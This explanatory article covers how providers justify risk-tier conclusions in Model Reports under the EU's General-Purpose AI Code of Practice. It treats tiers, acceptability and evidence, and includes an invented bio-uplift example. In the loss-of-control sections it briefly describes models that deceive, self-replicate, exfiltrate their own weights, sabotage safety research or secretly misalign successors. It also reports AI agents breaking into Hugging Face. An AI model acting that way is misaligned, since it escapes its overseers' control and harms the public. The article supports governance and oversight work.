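# How providers must justify "below the risk tier" conclusions in model reports under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

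## What is a Model Report, and who has to write one?

A Safety and Security Model Report, or Model Report, is a document that the developer of a highly capable AI model gives to the European AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In the report, the developer describes the model, the most serious harms that could come from it, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. For some risks, this argument must include a claim that the model stays below a level of danger that the developer itself defined.

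The Model Report comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives providers one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A provider here is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The Act binds every provider, but the Code of Practice is voluntary. Only its Safety and Security chapter, called "the Code" here, deals with Model Reports. Whether a provider has to write one depends on what kind of model it has and whether it has signed the Code.

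### Which models carry systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the documents that all providers of such models must produce: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". The Act links systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and to large-scale harm, meaning a significant effect on the EU market through the model's reach or through damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The group of models with these heavier duties therefore changes as the most advanced models improve.

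A model can enter the group in two ways, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Either technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. That threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 that the Commission uses as its mark for a general-purpose model.

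Training compute is a crude proxy for danger. A provider can contest the presumption by showing, from its model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission must also amend the compute threshold when technical progress makes it outdated, and describes it as "currently under review". In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing models presumed to pose systemic risk.

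The rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the European Commission explains. A developer that releases a model under an open licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, but not if the model carries systemic risk, as Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The same article mentions a transitional period for models that were already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines treats companies that adapt someone else's model as providers only in exceptional cases.

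### What Article 55 requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the Act contains four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. In the wording that the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 55*, they must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
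- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

That is nearly all the guidance the article gives. It contains no test for when a provider has evaluated enough, no definition of acceptable risk and no mention of a Model Report. The Code fills those gaps. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, announcing in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that thirteen independent experts had written it, including its chapters on transparency and copyright, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

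The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the four duties into ten commitments. Commitment 1 is to adopt a standing set of rules for managing risk. Commitments 2, 3 and 4 are to identify systemic risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and Commitment 6 covers security, especially preventing theft of the model's parameters. Commitment 7 is the Model Report. The last three cover responsibility for risk within the company, serious incidents, and record-keeping and publication.

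Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would give them. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, but they did not certify any particular company's use of it. Samwald and colleagues state this limit in the Code's opening objectives, which say that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could in principle implement every measure and still be found to have breached Article 55.

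A provider that does not sign the Code still has all four duties, but it cannot use the Code to show that it meets them. Under Article 55 it must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It need not produce a Model Report, though it would probably have to cover much of the same material to make its case. A provider can also sign only some chapters, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, it loses the benefit of the Code for the chapters it skips. Article 55 allows providers to rely on codes only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal European technical norm. The choice of route has also carried financial risk since 2 August 2026, because the Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*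 (2026).

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has committed to the Model Report but must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

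Meta is notably absent from the list of signatories. It announced its refusal before the first companies signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and it still had not signed a year later, when Soares wrote *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The number of signatories has changed somewhat since Euronews counted 26 at the start, and the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

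The number of signatories is a poor guide to the number of Model Reports, because a signatory must write one only for a model with systemic risk. A company may sign without having such a model, or before it has any model at all. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories produce two main documents, and each contains part of the argument about risk. The Safety and Security Framework (the "Framework") sets out the provider's standing rules for all its models. The Model Report applies those rules to a particular model.

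In the Framework, the provider describes how it assesses and mitigates risk, and it defines its systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk set mainly by what a model can do. It must justify those tiers, outline the safeguards a model would need at each one, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires the provider to confirm the Framework, meaning approve it through the company's own governance, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. The provider must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

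The Model Report comes later and is far more specific. It contains the model's test results, a description of its safeguards and a detailed justification for going ahead. Depending on the context, "model" covers the most advanced versions, the widely used ones, and those with few or no safeguards, so a provider cannot assess only the version that customers see. One report may cover several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

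The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. It may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must already justify why the risk is acceptable, though the provider can leave the test records for the full report. The Code does not require the provider to wait for a reply before releasing the model, so the decision to release remains the provider's.

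Outsiders do not normally see the Model Report. Article 55 places the information under the Act's confidentiality rules, and the Code commits signatories to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The public usually sees a system card instead, in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. A system card may overlap heavily with the Model Report, but it is a separate document.

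### The four specified risks

Providers must look for systemic risks of their own accord, across public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. But Samwald and colleagues also fixed four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must examine, whatever its own search turns up:

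- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person without the usual training to design or acquire them.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include goals that conflict with human intent, deception, self-replication and a model's autonomous work on building better AI.
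- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example through the automated discovery of software flaws.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A single event can fall into more than one category. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development, and the experts Soares cites considered it both a loss of control and a use of models for cyberattack.

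For the four listed systemic risks, a provider must define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use another criterion if tiers do not suit the risk. A below-tier conclusion is the finding that a model has not reached a given tier.

### The assessment in order

Providers must carry out the full assessment at least once before a model goes on the market. The example here covers only the cyber risk from a provider's new model that is unusually good at writing software.

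The provider begins by identifying the risk. Cyber offence is already on the Code's list of risks, so the main task is to write scenarios, which are concrete accounts of how the harm could happen. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find an unknown flaw in a power company's software and write the code to exploit it.

The next step is **analysis**. The provider gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, research literature and expert opinion. It also runs model evaluations, such as sets of questions, realistic hacking tasks or open-ended attempts by specialists to get dangerous help. These must include elicitation, the technical work that brings out the full range of what the model can do, so that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a poor test. In most cases, external evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence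 on the provider must also test the model. The provider uses all this to trace how the scenario might unfold and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues allow the estimate to be a probability distribution or a plain word such as "moderate".

Next the provider **decides** whether the risk is acceptable, a step known as the acceptance determination. It compares its findings with the tiers in its Framework, leaving a safety margin to allow for flawed tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. It considers each risk separately and all of them together. A below-tier conclusion informs this decision but doesn't determine it.

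If the provider does not find the risks acceptable, it must mitigate them and repeat the process from risk identification, though it need not redo work that still holds. It might filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted users, or keep the model off the market. It may develop the model further, sell it, or use it only once it finds the risks acceptable.

Finally, the provider **reports**, using the Model Report to set out the results, the justification and how it decided to go ahead. Between full assessments, it runs quick automated tests for as long as the model is in development or on the market. It runs these at trigger points set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. A worrying result can lead to another full assessment.

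## When is a risk below a tier, and does that make it acceptable?

A model is below a risk tier when it lacks the capability the provider chose to define that tier. Its risk is acceptable when the provider can justify going ahead with the model, given its safeguards and the people likely to use it. Either can be true without the other. Measure 4.1 of the Code contains the rules for both findings, and Measure 4.2 makes the decision to proceed depend on whether the risk is acceptable.

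### The conditions a tier must meet

Samwald and colleagues require the tiers for each specified risk to be appropriate and measurable, to refer to model capabilities, and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which here is assessing or reducing systemic risk. A provider whose only cyber tier was the ability to shut down every electricity grid in Europe would struggle to meet this condition, because it could never use the tier to decide when to add safeguards.

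The second condition is that a provider must define tiers by a model's capabilities (what it can do, such as find flaws in software). The provider may add the model's propensities (what it tends to do, such as deceive its users), risk estimates or other metrics, but may not use them in place of capabilities. One practical reason is that a developer can test capabilities before release but can only forecast harm.

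The Code does not define "measurable". On an ordinary reading, a tier is measurable if competent testers, given its definition, could examine the model and agree on whether it has reached the tier.

The last condition has the largest effect on the Model Report. Since a provider cannot replace tiers with other criteria for the specified risks, every Model Report depends on at least four below-tier conclusions, one for each risk, even if the model is very dangerous. For example, if a provider has three cyber tiers and its model has reached the first two, the provider must still show that the model has not reached the third. If the model has reached the third, the provider must define a fourth tier.

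The condition guarantees that there is always a tier above the model, but it doesn't specify how far above. A provider could set the next tier just above its model's latest test score or far above it. Readers of the report learn little from a below-tier conclusion unless they know what the tier is and why the provider set it there.

### Some tiers, and whether anyone could measure them

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains tiers written with the Code in mind. METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, wrote the document from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. It warns that the sample may not fully adhere to the Code and that developers are free to choose other tiers.

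METR's cyber tier covers a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at a cost comparable to or lower than that of human experts. Nobody can test this directly without attacking something, so METR adds a working definition, which a model meets if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A tester could check this by timing experts on a set of challenges, then running the model many times on those that take about eight hours and counting its successes. Testers who picked different challenges or experts might disagree about a borderline model.

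The working definition does not quite match the danger it stands for. It leaves out cost, so a model that solved the challenges at ten times the cost of hiring an expert would reach the tier without meeting the original description. Hacking challenges also do not reproduce a defended company network. METR itself notes that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm.

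The tier for chemical and biological weapons is harder to measure. It covers a model whose expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed in developing, acquiring or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The most direct test would be to have novices attempt comparable laboratory work with and without the model, but this is slow and expensive. METR instead compares a model's scores on biological-risk benchmarks with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, to treat these models as if they might have reached a similar threshold. METR presumes that any model with similar scores has reached the tier too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

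A provider can check its model against that presumption because benchmark scores are easy to compare. But the comparison measures similarity to three earlier models whose own danger was uncertain. The presumption is still cautious, because a provider with a high-scoring model has to produce evidence that the model is below the tier.

METR also leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this tier, reasoning that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that nuclear material is too hard to obtain. The Code's specified risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider that copied METR's tier would still have to justify why the radiological and nuclear part of the risk is acceptable, since no tier would cover it.

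For loss of control, METR offers two tiers. The first concerns AI research and development, because a model that speeds up the building of better AI could drive progress faster than people can oversee it. A model reaches this tier if it can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles the pace of machine-learning researchers' work. The first test resembles the cyber one. The second needs an experiment comparing researchers' work with and without the model, or weaker evidence such as staff surveys and the share of code that AI writes. Since either test is enough, a provider that claims its model is below the tier must rule out both, and excellent data on the first does not make up for relying on a casual survey for the second.

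METR's other loss-of-control tier covers models that could sabotage an AI company from inside, such as by getting their own parameters out of the company, corrupting important safety research, or secretly making later AI systems pursue the wrong goals. METR suggests that such sabotage would require high reliability on long projects, but it gives no score or test for deciding whether a model has reached the tier. As written, the tier therefore fails the measurability condition. METR acknowledges that its descriptions do not always explain how to measure a tier. A signatory that wanted to use this one would have to supply its own test.

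### Why harmful manipulation resists tiers

For harmful manipulation, METR copied the Code's description of the risk and noted that a developer should define a measurable tier, but put an ellipsis where the definition would go. It did suggest safeguards, including publishing the instructions that govern the model's behaviour, banning manipulative uses, and working with social media platforms to limit uses that would favour particular political groups.

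Much of the difficulty with manipulation comes from the nature of the risk, which can involve whole populations. The Code puts particular weight on long conversations and on targets who cannot reasonably detect the influence. In cyber offence, a single successful break-in is a recognisable harm, and testers can rank challenges by how long experts take to solve them. Manipulation of a population may involve tiny changes in millions of people, none of which would look alarming in a test. Its scale also depends on how many people the model reaches, whereas the Code requires providers to define tiers by capabilities.

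Manipulation is also hard to test for. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes people's opinions, and METR lists work on the persuasiveness of language models and of AI-written propaganda among its suggested evaluations. But volunteers usually know they are in an experiment, while the Code puts particular emphasis on people who are unaware of the influence. A high score also doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, because a model that is good at convincing people to get vaccinated may be equally good at convincing them not to vote.

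A provider could still define a measurable tier. For instance, a model might reach the tier if it changes participants' opinions more than professional campaigners do in the same controlled experiment. Anyone with enough money and volunteers could test this. The provider would then have to justify the tier by arguing that a model less persuasive than professional campaigners in an experiment cannot distort an election by talking to many more people than they could. That is much harder than measuring persuasiveness, but the provider can't avoid it because the Code requires tiers for this risk.

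### From "below the tier" to "acceptable"

Reaching a tier does not rule out release; otherwise there would be little point in a Framework outlining safeguards for each tier. In METR's sample, a developer that expects its model to reach the cyber tier must first have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's parameters. Before it offers the model to outsiders, it must check the identity of users who want the advanced cyber functions, watch for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The chemical and biological tier requires stronger safeguards. Among other things, the developer must verify that thousands of hours of attempts have failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards, and must not release the model's parameters openly. METR adds that its suggested safeguards may not be enough for their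 tiers.

Conversely, a model can be below a tier and still pose an unacceptable risk, and this case matters more for judging a below-tier conclusion. A tier stands for a level of risk, but capability is only one of the things that determine risk. Samwald and colleagues list many others, including the number of users, the tools the model can operate, how easily people can strip out its safeguards, and any tendency to resist changes to its goals. Suppose two models can each solve six-hour hacking challenges half the time, which puts both below METR's eight-hour tier. One is available only through a monitored service, and anyone can download and modify the other. The second model is more dangerous, even though both are below the tier.

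For this reason, Measure 4.1 also requires the provider to describe how it will use its tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The provider must then justify how using the tiers this way "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. The word "ensures" means that the provider must do more than state that it considered the tiers and was comfortable with the result.

METR's sample shows how easily a developer could overlook this second duty. It explains that a model at its cyber tier would be dangerous because it would automate attacks that now need teams of skilled people, making destructive attacks larger and more frequent. That is a reason to set a tier somewhere near that level, but it doesn't show that a model is safe enough if it succeeds 45% of the time, or manages seven-hour challenges but not eight-hour ones. The safety margin that a provider must leave below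 each tier helps with such near misses, but the provider still has to explain why risk at the lower level is tolerable.

A provider needs to justify the overall risk separately, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. For example, if a provider estimates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe from its model for each of the four specified risks, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A provider that tolerates up to 2% for each risk but only 3% in total would accept each risk separately but reject the model. Real risks are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is better placed to escape human control.

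The Code sets no formula for combining risks. METR points to three existing approaches. A developer can set a ceiling on probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It can instead list severe outcomes to avoid, or score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. METR's own sample adopts none of these approaches. It lists the evidence the developer will consider, such as test results and possible scale of harm, and commits the developer to a structured decision, but sets no level at which the decision must be "no".

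Measure 4.2 makes that decision binding. Unless the provider finds the risks acceptable, it may not develop the model further, sell it or use it. "Use" includes use by the provider itself, so a company that judged a model too dangerous to sell could not keep it for its own engineers. The measure also applies when a provider can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable. In either case, the provider must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

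That rule is strict, but it depends on the provider's own finding, and a provider that sets lenient criteria will seldom find its risks unacceptable.

### Do providers set their own bar?

Providers largely set their own tiers. The Code contains no list of tiers and no maximum probability of harm. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the final version has less detail on risk frameworks and relies more on general principles. It suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a consensus to emerge from the market. A critic can add that providers may also revise their tiers, so a company has an incentive to raise a tier if its next model is about to reach it and would then need expensive safeguards.

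Defenders of this approach can point first to the duty to justify, which continues after the first version of the Framework. Whenever a provider changes the Framework, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version. A provider can still raise a tier just before its model would have reached it, but it must leave the AI Office a dated explanation.

The second defence is that the Framework must be "state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, defined as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. A provider therefore cannot defend a weak tier just by showing that its competitors have the same one. But the standard is still relative. If research has not yet produced a good way to measure manipulation, for example, the state of the art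 in that field is poor, and a provider can match it with a poor tier.

A Framework can contain every required part and still be inadequate. METR said in the November 2025 version of its sample Framework that it did not believe the document was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A provider could follow the sample closely and fill in every blank, and METR would still not vouch for the result.

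The remaining safeguard is review by the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that the AI Office can demand the documents and information it needs to check compliance with Article 55, and can evaluate a model itself if these prove insufficient. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. The requests on safety and security concerned protection of the models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq does not list risk tiers among the subjects.

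These checks make it harder for a provider to choose its tiers arbitrarily, but they don't set a common standard. Two signatories can set different tiers for the same risk and both comply if each can defend its choice. Because the Code sets no numerical limit, an official who thinks a tier is too lenient has to show that the provider's reasons are bad, which is slower and easier to dispute than pointing to a limit.

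### When a competitor has already released something dangerous

Some developers' Frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if others have already released comparable models. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model already creates a 5% chance of some disaster, and releasing a similar model would raise this to 5.2%. The developer can argue that its release adds only 0.2 percentage points, and that it would lose customers by withholding the model without making the world much safer.

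Such a clause allows a provider to call a risk acceptable when it would otherwise have rejected it. The clause doesn't change whether the risk is below a tier, because a model that can solve eight-hour hacking challenges can do so regardless of what competitors sell.

Whether Measure 4.1 permits this depends partly on the meaning of risks "stemming from the model". A provider could argue that harm that would have happened anyway does not stem from its model. But the phrase could also mean that the provider must judge what its model enables people to do, even if they could do the same with another product. The Code accepts an argument from marginal risk in one place. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download, since a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker one. The rules on acceptance contain no similar exemption.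 The security exemption also depends on a fact that outsiders can check and nobody can easily reverse, whereas a rival may still fix or withdraw a model it offers as a service.

The more serious worry is that several companies could reason this way, each citing the others' releases as grounds for lowering its own safeguards, until all of them are running risks that none would have accepted alone. These comparisons would also rest on limited knowledge, because companies cannot normally inspect one another's models or safeguards.

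At the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The European Commission says the AI Office chairs the Taskforce, a group of signatories, to keep the Code's application coherent. CADE's report describes the clauses as dealing with providers that advance their models' capabilities in response to unsafe competitors, while its *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes them as dealing with providers that change their approach to safety.

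The AI Office has thus neither banned marginal-risk clauses nor accepted them as an ordinary part of a Framework. CADE reports no example of an exceptional circumstance and no list of appropriate safeguards. What counts as exceptional matters a great deal because leading developers release new models every few months. If a competitor's latest release counted, a provider could invoke the clause almost whenever it liked.

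## What must the report say to justify the conclusion?

The Model Report must give the provider's reasons for finding a model's risks acceptable (Measure 7.2 of the Code) and the evidence for those reasons (Measure 7.3). It must also describe the model (Measure 7.1), so that the AI Office knows exactly what the claims are about.

### Describing the model

Under Measure 7.1, the provider must outline the model's design, training and capabilities, and explain how it differs from the provider's other models on the market. The provider must also list the versions on sale or in use and explain how their risks and safeguards differ. A below-tier conclusion can be true of one version and false of another. For example, a model that fails a hacking task in an ordinary chat may succeed once it can run commands on a computer, so a provider that tested only the chat version has no grounds for a claim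 about both.

The provider must also describe how people use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate AI models. For example, if a company used its new model to grade the model's own safety tests, the AI Office would have reason to check those grades more closely.

Finally, Samwald and colleagues require the provider to specify how it intends the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse to help, and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). It is particularly useful for judging loss of control, because testers need to know the developer's intentions to tell whether a model has departed from them.

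### Giving the reasons

Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin. The provider has to show what the model can do and that this falls short of the tier by at least the margin. A below-tier conclusion is only part of the justification, so the provider also has to explain why the risk at that level is acceptable given the model's safeguards and likely users.

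The provider's Framework will already cover some of this in general terms. The Code lets a provider refer to documents it has already sent to the AI Office, so the provider need not repeat the general argument, but it does have to apply that argument to the model. For instance, a Framework might justify a cyber tier by assuming that only vetted customers will have access, and that reasoning would not apply to a model that anyone can download.

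A provider that invokes a marginal-risk clause would also have to explain here what makes its circumstances exceptional.

The provider must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, such as users connecting the model to more powerful tools. This requirement makes the provider state the assumptions behind its argument, which the AI Office can then question.

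Finally, Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain how it decided to proceed. The provider must disclose whether outside parties such as governments influenced the decision, and whether and how it used the findings of independent external evaluators. It doesn't have to follow the evaluators' advice, but if they raised concerns and it released the model anyway, an honest account would reveal this.

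### Supplying the evidence

Measure 7.3 first requires the report to describe how the provider identified the risks and what its risk modelling showed. Risk modelling is the analysis of the steps by which the model could lead to harm. It helps the AI Office judge whether the provider ran the right tests. For example, if the modelling showed that amateurs usually fail at practical laboratory work, the model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam would be weak evidence about the risk.

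The provider must then give its estimate of each risk and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. The comparison shows how much the argument depends on the safeguards. Whether someone can get around them matters less if the risk is low in both cases. If the risk is low only with safeguards, the provider is mostly arguing that they will hold, and Samwald and colleagues require it to test them more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them. For a below-tier conclusion, the fully elicited case matters most, because training a model to refuse a request doesn't necessarily remove its ability to fulfil it.

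The provider must also report all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the risks. This stops it from reporting only the reassuring ones, although it makes the initial judgement about what is relevant. For each evaluation, it must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines (the scores of people who attempted the same tasks). For example, a model that scores 40% is close to expert level if specialists average 45%, but far behind if they average 95%.

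The provider must also attach at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that it cannot pick flattering ones. Officials can use the samples to check whether the model made a real attempt at the task, whether the grading was fair, and whether a software fault spoiled the test.

Five samples are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If a fault in the test made the model fail half of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five random samples would show the fault is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the fault affected one attempt in ten, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The Code partly compensates by letting the AI Office ask for more samples. The provider must also include any record of a model's step-by-step work that materially affects understanding of the risk, even if it was not in the random sample.

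The rest of Measure 7.3 gives the AI Office a sense of how far to trust these results and how long they will stay valid. The provider describes:

- its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products, and how uncertain these are;
- what access and resources its own testers and any outside evaluators had;
- its safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures;
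- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The development plans affect the safety margin, because a model just below a tier in March may well be above it by June if the provider intends to keep training it.

### A biological-weapons example

Suppose a company's Model Report contained only this argument:

> Testing showed no significant uplift in novices' ability to develop biological weapons. The model is therefore below the tier, and its risk is acceptable.

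"Uplift" here means how much more people can do with the model than without it. The AI Office could learn almost nothing from a claim about "significant" uplift, even a true one, because "significant" might mean large enough to matter or merely statistically significant.

Suppose the company had tested 120 people with no training in biology. Half could use the model and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Each had to write a plan for producing a harmless virus that resembles dangerous ones. Of the 60 people in each group, 12 with the model and 9 without it wrote a workable plan. That difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the success rate without the model. If the company's tier starts at a doubling of the success rate, this test cannot show that the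 model is below it.

The company therefore runs a larger study and rewrites its argument:

> This model is below Biological Tier 2, which a model reaches if novices who use it are at least twice as likely to write a workable production plan as novices with only the internet. The company's risk modelling concerns a small group without laboratory training that tries to make and release a known virus. A language model is most likely to help with the planning step, so the company gave 900 novices a day to plan the production of a harmless stand-in virus. Of the 300 with only the internet, 45 succeeded (15%), compared with 47 of the 300 who also had the commercial version of the model (16%) and 54 of the 300 who had a version without safeguards, which engineers had spent four weeks tuning for biology (18%). Virologists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. When 40 other virologists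 attempted the task, 32 succeeded (80%). The version without safeguards multiplied the success rate by 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.7. To allow for later improvements and for abilities that the test missed, the company applies the tier's safeguards once the top of this interval reaches 1.8. The company estimates the probability that the model will enable an attack as very low with safeguards and low without them, and the severity as very high in both cases. It considers the risk acceptable because few people are likely to attempt such an attack, the model gives them little help with planning, and its filters block most requests for that help. This justification would fail if a laboratory study found a much larger effect, or if the model gained access to specialised biological design tools. An outside evaluator reviewed the study and recommended a laboratory trial. The chief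 risk officer supported release on condition that the company start one within two months, and the chief executive agreed. The annex contains the test instructions, the scoring rules, five random transcripts from each group that used the model, and one transcript in which the model corrected a serious mistake in a novice's plan.

The company and its numbers are invented, and a real report would be far longer. It would also need to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which belong to the same specified risk.

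The AI Office can challenge the second version more easily because the company commits to a number, whereas METR's sample tier uses the word "significantly". An official can ask why the company chose a doubling, and whether a margin of 0.2 is enough when the confidence interval ends so close to the limit. The official can also point out that writing a plan is different from carrying it out in a laboratory, which is presumably why the outside evaluator wanted a trial.

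The official could accept the below-tier conclusion but reject the finding that the risk is acceptable. A 20% increase in the number of amateurs with a workable plan might be too much when one success could kill thousands of people. The company's reply depends heavily on its claim that few people will try. Its study provides no evidence for that claim, so the company would need other evidence, such as records of past attacks and attempts.

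### When the conclusion arrives before the evidence

If a provider uses the 15-business-day extension, its interim report need only contain the material required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Measure 7.5 covers changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The provider can submit the model description, evaluation results and outside evaluators' reports up to three weeks after release.

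In the biological example, the AI Office could learn on release day that the model had multiplied novices' success rate by 1.2, but still have to wait for the grading rules and transcripts. It would probably receive at least the main results, since a justification without any results could hardly be called detailed.

A provider that uses the extension must still complete the full risk assessment before release, so the evidence must exist by then. Commitment 7 refers to "creating" the Model Report before release, while Measure 7.7 allows a delay only in "providing" it. On a strict reading, the full report should therefore be finished by release day, which leaves the extension with little purpose beyond final checks and internal approvals. A more relaxed reading would let the provider finish writing up its completed tests during the three weeks. On either reading, a test that began after release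 couldn't have supported the decision to release, and the dates in the test records should show when it began.

Samwald and colleagues included the extension "to facilitate the placing on the market" of a model. It helps providers because testing may continue until shortly before a launch, and documenting hundreds of results takes time. But officials lose up to three weeks in which they could have found a mistake. That matters most if the provider lets people download the model's parameters, because copies will have spread by the time officials receive the evidence, and nobody can recall them.

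The good-faith condition lets the AI Office limit this problem, but the Code does not define good faith for this purpose or set out a procedure for deciding whether a provider has acted in good faith. A provider whose earlier interim reports turned out to be misleading would presumably find it harder to get another extension.

### Who makes the decision

The Code does not name the person who must approve a model's release, and it leaves approval of the Model Report, like that of the Framework, to the company's own governance. But Measure 8.1 does require the company to divide up four responsibilities for risk, and it presumes that a company has done this properly if it follows a suggested arrangement:

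- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership**, which means managing the risk, belongs to executives who also run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring**, including the risk assessments themselves, belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
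- **Assurance**, which means checking for the board that the whole process works, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit.

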